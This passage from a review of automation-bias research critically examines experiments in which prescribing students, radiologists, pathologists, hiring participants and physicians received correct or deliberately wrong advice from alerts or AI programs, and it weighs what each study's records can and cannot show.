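Unlike the stop-and-ask experiment with the simulated spacecraft, this one had a baseline, in which students worked without alerts. When students had opened the dangerous medicine's page, they still prescribed it in 35% of cases without alerts and 46% of cases in which the software had failed to warn them. That difference could easily be chance, because the second group had only 37 cases. People overlook things in drug references even without automation, and these figures are not good evidence that the software made it worse.

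By contrast, students made few commission errors without alerts. They withheld the safe medicine in only 19 of 240 cases, including those where they had not opened its page. The false alerts must therefore have caused most of the 51 commission errors that students made after opening the page.

Lyell and colleagues compare these errors to looking-but-not-seeing, but the logs are not enough to tell whether that happened. A click on the simulated spacecraft revealed a single reading, whereas here it opened a page of text. A student might have closed the page before reaching the relevant part, which would be incomplete cross-checking. Another might have read the whole page without knowing how it applied to the patient. A third might have understood that the medicine was safe and still withheld it because that felt more cautious, which would be discounting.

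A false alert is also hard to disprove. A student can confirm a correct alert by finding the warning on the medicine's page, but to reject a false one, they have to read enough to be confident that the page doesn't mention the problem. The pilots who received a false fire warning faced a similar difficulty.

Students had to give a reason only when they overrode an alert, so their explanations do not establish why some followed false alerts. One student who correctly rejected a false alert wrote, "There is not any interaction listed on the drug information," but there is no similar record from students who wrongly removed the medicine. This requirement also made it slightly less work to follow an alert than to reject it.

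Among students who opened the handbook at least once in a scenario with faulty alerts, those who made a commission error spent 23.6% of their time reading it, compared with 29.7% for those who made no such error. In a scenario of typical length with three medicines, that is a difference of about ten seconds. The students who erred may have skimmed. But the extra reading, like the controllers' extra looks at the radar, could be a result of noticing the problem. The figures also include time spent on every page, not just the relevant one.

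### Lower load among students who missed the danger

Students who missed dangerous medicines reported a significantly lower cognitive load than those who caught them, according to a separate analysis that Lyell and colleagues summarise in the 2019 paper. If overload had caused the misses, the students who made them should have reported a higher load. For commission errors, there was no difference in reported load.

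The lower load suggests that these students had capacity left to check and did not use it. Lyell and colleagues agree, describing the students as "cognitive misers", people who prefer quick, adequate thinking to slow, accurate thinking. The students' use of the handbook also fits this view, since they spent 34% of their time on it without alerts, 27% with faulty alerts and 18% with correct ones.

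However, catching an error creates work. A student who suspects that a dose is too high must look it up, compare it with the patient's details and decide what to do, while a student who suspects nothing enters the prescription. The second student would report a lower load even if both had started with the same effort. In that case, missing the error would have caused the low load, rather than the other way round.

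The commission errors do not fit neatly with either explanation. Rejecting a false alert takes effort because the student has to enter a reason and will usually want to check the handbook first. If extra work after noticing a problem raised the load, or if students obeyed to save effort, those who rejected the alert should have reported a higher load than those who obeyed. Perhaps an alert makes everyone stop and think, which would narrow the gap.

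People's ratings of load are also hard to interpret because a task can feel easy for different reasons. Students may find the work easy because they know the drugs well, and make few errors, or because they don't realise how much there is to check, and make many. The ratings are useful evidence against the idea that most of the students who missed the danger felt swamped, but they can't show that those students were lazy.

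### How hard the advice is to check

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* links complacency with handling several tasks at once. The students had only one task, but faulty alerts still misled them.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, had already questioned whether the number of tasks is what matters. They searched for studies published between 1983 and 2015 in which people made errors with an automated aid that they could have checked, on a task they could have done by hand. Of the 890 papers they found, 40 met their criteria, and only six of those were about health care. They rated each task for verification complexity, meaning how complex it is to check whether the aid is right.

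A gauge with a red zone is simple to verify, because a person only has to see whether the pointer is in the red. A prescription is more complex to verify, because the safety of a drug can depend on the dose, the patient's other conditions and every other drug on the list. Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in some single tasks, typically diagnostic tasks that were complex to verify. They suggested that bias depends on the cognitive load of the decision, and that several easy tasks together can be as difficult as one hard task. This would fit the finding that people neglected the engine gauges only when they had other tasks.

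The prescribing experiment supports the claim that bias can occur in a single task, but not the further prediction that bias increases as the aid becomes harder to check. The shorter scenarios contained six pieces of information that could affect one another, which makes 15 possible pairs, and the longer ones contained 17, which makes 136. Most of those pairs are irrelevant, but the student has to know which ones. Students found the longer scenarios significantly more demanding, yet when the alerts were faulty, they made slightly fewer errors of both kinds in the longer scenarios than in the shorter ones. The results are compatible with omission errors being at most about six percentage points higher in the longer scenarios.

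This is a weak test for the false alerts, because each alert named the medicine and described the supposed problem, so a student could check it on one handbook page however many other medicines were on the list. The missing alerts are a better test, because a student has to consider every medicine on the list to be sure that nothing is wrong. Even so, the students missed no more of the dangerous medicines when the list had eight medicines than when it had three.

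Lyell and colleagues offer two explanations. The scenarios may have differed too little, since students without alerts did about equally well in both. Alternatively, even the short scenarios may have been complex enough to produce bias, so adding complexity made no difference. The second explanation is possible, but it could account for almost any failure to find an effect unless researchers first specify how much complexity is enough to produce bias.

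There is some evidence that people checked less thoroughly when tasks were more complex. Students who used the handbook spent 34% of their time on it in the short scenarios, which had three medicines, and 20% in the long ones, which had eight. Based on median scenario times, that is roughly a minute in both cases, so they spent less time checking each medicine in the long scenarios. People also made slightly less complete checks of harder faults on the simulated spacecraft. But the students were not significantly less likely to open the page for the dangerous medicine in the long scenarios, which may be why their errors did not increase.

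Lyell and colleagues also describe a 2014 study by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, in which general practitioners chose medicines for written cases and could change their answers after seeing computer advice. Wrong advice led some of them to abandon correct answers. Without advice, they were less accurate on difficult cases than on moderately difficult ones, but difficulty had no effect on commission errors. The study extends the finding to practising doctors and is a second case in which a harder task did not produce more bias. However, advice on a difficult case is not always difficult to check.

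The evidence for verification complexity therefore comes mainly from comparing different studies. This is risky because the studies also differ in other ways, such as whether the aid gives the user an answer. Lyell and Coiera also found that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition, so the absence of bias in some easier tasks may reflect weak experiments.

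The review's emphasis on cognitive load seems to conflict with the lower load among students who missed the danger, but both could be right. Complexity may discourage many students from checking a prescription thoroughly, rather than overload them as they check. Those who skip the thorough check would then have a lower load.

Lyell and Coiera suggest that reducing cognitive load might reduce automation bias. If people skip the check because of the effort it takes, this would work only if it made the check itself easier, for example by showing the relevant line of the handbook beside the alert. Giving people less to do might not help. Students who had three medicines to prescribe instead of eight found the work less demanding but missed just as many of the dangerous ones.

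## AI advice in diagnosis and hiring

In the prescribing experiment, participants could find out whether an alert was correct by reading the right page of the drug handbook. A radiologist who disagrees with an AI program about a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) has to rely mainly on the image, and two good radiologists may read the same image differently.

### Made-up suggestions for 27 radiologists

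*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested whether wrong suggestions would sway radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

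Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly after a wrong suggestion.

Every image came with a suggestion, so we don't know how the radiologists would have done alone. If the inexperienced ones would have got 60% right, the correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and the wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have got 40% right, the correct suggestions raised it by about 40 points and the wrong ones lowered it by about 20. The 60-point gap therefore combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice.

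The suggestions clearly influenced the radiologists, but the ratings don't show how, just as the button presses in the 1999 flight experiment didn't. A radiologist who barely looked at the image could give the same wrong rating as one who saw the finding, hesitated between two ratings, and chose the one the program suggested.

The percentages are a poor guide to how often radiologists follow wrong advice at work, because the error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use and no patient depended on the ratings. It may matter little that the advice seemed to come from a machine. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether it came from an AI system or a human expert.

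According to Imaging Technology News (2023), Dratsch's team planned to use eye tracking next. Logging mouse clicks is cheaper and can at least show which information people never opened.

### Job applicants on a dashboard

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) used such a log to study hiring. Their 93 participants, nine in ten of them full-time students, acted as HR managers. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants using a dashboard. Its front page showed an AI assessment of how well each applicant suited the job. Participants could click through to a summary of each applicant's background, then to more detailed pages, and finally to a chat in which the applicant had answered questions about personality.

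The researchers planted three errors in the assessments for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it had not recognised an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by leaving the front page.

Participants who spent more time on the summaries and detailed pages, and opened more of them, chose more of the five best applicants. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.49, so the strongest accounts for about a quarter of the variation in scores. These correlations may partly reflect ability, since people who judge applicants well may also know which pages are worth opening.

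Kupfer and colleagues correlated total checking with total scores, which does not show whether a participant who chose an overrated applicant had opened that applicant's pages. The prescribing study matched each error to the relevant handbook page. Matching each bad choice to the applicant's pages in the same way would have shown how many of these choices followed an incomplete check.

The researchers also tried to make people check more. About a third of the participants read a warning that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to verify the assessments. Another third read that they were responsible for the decision under European data protection law and would have to explain their reasoning afterwards. The rest received only a description of the dashboard.

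Participants who had read the warning opened an average of 15 detailed pages for the first job, compared with eight in the group that received only the description. For the second job, they opened more of the personality chats, 2.3 compared with 1.2. Most other measures of checking did not differ significantly. The message about responsibility had no significant effect on checking or choices, although accountability had reduced errors among students in one of the flight experiments.

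The extra checking did not lead to better choices. The warned participants chose an average of 4.39 of the five best applicants for each job, while the groups given only the description averaged 4.10 and 4.46. The warned participants rated their own decisions more highly, so the warning may have increased their confidence without improving their accuracy.

Every group averaged more than four out of five, which left little room for improvement. The groups were also small, so the results for the first job don't rule out a benefit of up to about 0.7 applicants. But some of the extra checking was probably in the wrong place, because a chat about personality is unlikely to reveal a missing qualification or an overlooked title. For the first job, the warned participants also spent less time on the summaries on average (121 seconds compared with 234), so they may have opened more pages but read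 them less carefully.

Changing the front page did not help either. Half of the participants saw a single percentage score for each applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those who saw the single score left the front page sooner, but they checked about as much on the other pages and chose equally well.

### Cancers that the program did not mark

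A click log would be of little use for finding out what a radiologist examined in a mammogram, because a mammogram has no pages to open. Eye tracking can help by recording where the radiologist looked, but it can't establish what they noticed, since radiologists have looked straight at an image of a gorilla without noticing it.

In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the UK National Health Service's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI program that marked suspicious areas. The researchers chose the cases so that the program missed a cancer in 14, marked something harmless in another 14, and was right about the remaining 32.

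Of the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers caught a median of 71% (about ten) without AI and 39% (between five and six) with it. Unlike in the experiment with made-up ratings, the same people read the same images with and without AI. They all read without AI first, but remembering the images should have helped them the second time, so the order probably doesn't explain the drop.

With AI, the readers also made slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases (0.44 compared with 0.47). *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as attributing the missed cancers to reduced search effort. If readers searched less because they saw no mark, they did not check the images fully.

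However, the change in gaze is very small compared with the change in sensitivity. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases without marks. Over 25 seconds, the difference in fixation rate comes to less than one fixation. Losing one fixation could matter a great deal if it would have landed on the cancer, but the rate for a whole case does not show where the reader looked.

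A reader may also have looked at the cancer and taken it for normal tissue, perhaps because the program had not marked it. Or the reader may have noticed something slightly suspicious and dismissed it because it was unmarked. The most informative cases would be cancers that a reader found without the program but missed with it. If the reader looked at the cancer both times, a reduced search probably would not explain the miss.

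Surprisingly, the readers correctly cleared 39% of these cancer-free cases with the harmless marks on the screen, compared with only 21% without AI. Hall reports that an accompanying editorial credited the readers with good judgement for not being misled by the marks.

They may instead have followed the program. It marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100 and displayed the score with the mark. AuntMinnie describes a normal mammogram with three marks, which scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged something on it when they read alone, but only two did so with the program. The analysis counts a mark with a score of 35 as a false alarm, but a reader could easily take the score to mean that the area was probably harmless.

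If so, the same reliance on the program could explain both results. The readers became less suspicious when they saw no mark or a low score, so they missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Their fixations on the wrongly marked cases were also shorter with AI (0.54 seconds compared with 0.56). The researchers saw this as a sign of a more superficial review, but the difference is very small, and the readers' decisions on these cases had improved.

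The study shows that experienced readers with AI advice can overlook a cancer they would have found alone. It cannot be used to estimate how many cancers AI causes readers to miss in ordinary screening, because it had only ten readers, one program, and errors in almost half of the cases.

AI can also help radiologists by guiding where they look. In an eye-tracking study described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI and focused more on suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that the researchers recognised this might raise concerns about automation bias. A mark on one cancer may draw attention away from another that the program has missed.

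In the pilot study *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read chest X-rays with simulated computer marks. The main analysis covered only cases where the marks were right, so it cannot test why people follow wrong advice.

### Estimates that moved part of the way

Pathologists often estimate by eye what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells when they examine it under a microscope. Some genetic tests work reliably only if that percentage is high enough. Because the estimate is a number, researchers can measure how far advice shifts it.

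Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years' experience, to make such estimates for 20 images. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again, this time with an AI program's estimate on the screen. In each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The program was real, and its estimates were very accurate for about half of the images and noticeably wrong for the rest. It displayed the cells it had detected, so the experts could compare its count with the tissue.

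On average, the AI reduced the error in the experts' estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points when they had one.

The researchers counted cases of automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one kind of DNA test requires. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (7%), an expert who had been correct without the program switched to the wrong side in agreement with it. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong switched to the correct side. By this measure, agreeing with the program did slightly more harm than good, although it reduced the average error.

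Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other medical fields found similar rates, between 6% and 11%. However, the 560 assessments include those in which the program was right or the expert had already been wrong, where this kind of error was impossible. Suppose, for illustration, that the program was on the wrong side of 25% for five of the 20 images, and that the experts had been right when working alone in 110 of the 140 assessments of those images. They would then have switched to a wrong answer in 35% of the 110 assessments where they could have been misled.

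An expert can make this error without trusting the program more than herself. If her own estimate is 20% and the program's is 40%, she might settle on 28%. The weight she gives the advice is the distance she moved divided by the distance between the two estimates, or 8/20 = 0.4. That is less than the weight she gives her own estimate, but it is enough to move her across the 25% line.

Rosbach and colleagues' statistical model suggests that the experts roughly averaged their own first estimates with the program's. It predicted the final estimate by giving a weight of 0.55 to the expert's first estimate and 0.44 to the program's. The researchers call the program's influence "anchoring", a tendency to stay too close to a figure one has been given. But averaging two estimates is often a good idea, because their errors partly cancel out. The researchers also cite research suggesting that a weight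 of about one half is generally rational for independent, well-meant advice.

The 0.44 probably overstates the program's influence. People who estimate the same image twice usually give two different answers, and if the first was much too low, the second tends to be higher. The second also then tends to be closer to the estimate of any reasonably accurate program, even if they never saw that estimate. A group that made both estimates without AI would have shown how much of the shift happens anyway, and how many of the 38 switches were ordinary inconsistency, since someone who says 22% one day may well say 27% two weeks later.

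Time pressure did not make the switches more common, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. The wrong estimates were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 points compared with 19.4), but with only 19 in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. On a separate measure of reliance that runs from 0 to 1, the experts averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it, a significant but small increase.

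More experienced experts relied on the program less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. Experts who were more confident when working with the program relied on it more, but this may be because people feel surer of an answer when a program agrees with it.

These estimates measure how much weight the advice received, but not whether the expert examined the tissue properly. An expert who studied the cells and saw that the program had miscounted some could arrive at the same 28% as one who only glanced at the image.

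Displaying the detected cells may have made the advice easier to check or more persuasive, but the experiment had no version without the display. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations often fail to improve decision accuracy or reduce automation bias.

### Doctors who consult a language model

A language model can offer a diagnosis in fluent prose, but to check it, a doctor may have to do much of the reasoning needed to diagnose the patient independently.

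Sánchez describes a trial that Qazi and colleagues published in 2026. In it, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training about AI worked on six written cases and could choose to consult a language model's suggestions. One randomly chosen group received the suggestions unaltered. The researchers planted serious errors in the other group's suggestions for three of the cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately.

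Training therefore did not make the physicians immune to wrong advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without advice. The group with planted errors had three good suggestions replaced by bad ones, so part of the difference between the groups may reflect the loss of good advice. Consulting the model was also optional, so some physicians may never have seen a planted error. If so, the average understates the effect on those who did.

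The lower scores also don't show whether physicians skimmed the case after reading the model's answer, or noticed a symptom that didn't fit but assumed the model was right.

An earlier trial found that access to a language model had almost no effect on physicians' scores. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians complex written cases and randomly allowed some of them to use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference was two percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The model alone scored 92%.

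If the physicians had adopted all of the model's answers, they should have scored close to 92%. Perhaps they asked it poor questions and so never received its best answers. They may also have kept to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions, which would be the opposite of automation bias. The researchers proposed these explanations but did not test them.

The two trials are compatible. Goh and colleagues did not plant any errors, so their result does not show that physicians would have resisted wrong advice. A physician who gives every suggestion a little weight could diagnose only slightly better with good suggestions and still do worse with bad ones. Another might judge suggestions by how plausible they sound, and so reject some correct ones and accept some wrong ones.

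### What the records can separate

The experiments with wrong advice differ in which of the three ways of accepting it they could identify.

| Experiment | Evidence never opened or looked at | Evidence viewed but not taken in | Evidence judged weaker than the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Kupfer and colleagues | Partly, from the pages opened | No | No |
| Taib and colleagues | Partly, from gaze | Partly, from gaze | No |
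| Rosbach and colleagues | No | No | Partly, from the weight given to the advice |
| Qazi and colleagues | No | No | No |

A fairly simple addition to the mammogram experiments could fill many of these gaps, especially in the last column. Researchers could track readers' eye movements and, as in the spacecraft experiment, stop readers right after a decision to ask what they had noticed, including anything they had dismissed. A reader who points to the missed cancer and explains why she thought it was harmless has weighed the evidence.

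### Experts in their own work

Experts may resist wrong advice better when they do familiar work with the information they normally have, but the evidence is mixed. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found that studies disagree about whether experts show automation bias, even when the AI plays a similar role and offers a single recommendation. Several found little or no sign of it. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that the results conflict because studies use different tasks and participants, often with too little context and too few of the system's intended users.

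There are good reasons to expect experts to do better at real work than in experiments. They can often decide from the raw data without an explanation from the AI, and their mistakes have consequences. Experiments also tend to remove evidence that experts would normally use. The pathology experts, for instance, had no clinical information or other views of the slide.

But experts also have less reason to be suspicious in real work. The mammography program in the eye-tracking study was wrong in 28 of 60 cases, while a program in routine use may be right hundreds of times in a row. If experts check less as a result, they could do worse when the program fails than they would in an experiment.

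Some of the strongest evidence that AI helps in real screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76).

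This is good evidence that the AI did more good than harm, but it does not show that readers had no automation bias. Suppose seven in 1,000 women have cancer, the program fails to mark one in ten of those cancers, and readers detect 39% of the unmarked ones instead of 71%, as in the eye-tracking study. The readers would then miss about 0.2 more cancers per 1,000 women because of the AI. The trial could easily have found its 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 despite such a loss.

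Another study from routine practice suggests that AI may affect how experts search even when it is switched off. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who use colonoscopy to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before their clinics introduced an AI program that marks possible growths, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI.

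The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the researchers did not choose at random who would use the program. But if the decline is real and the program caused it, these doctors had become less likely to find growths without the program's help. They would also be less likely to notice a growth that the program missed while it was switched on.
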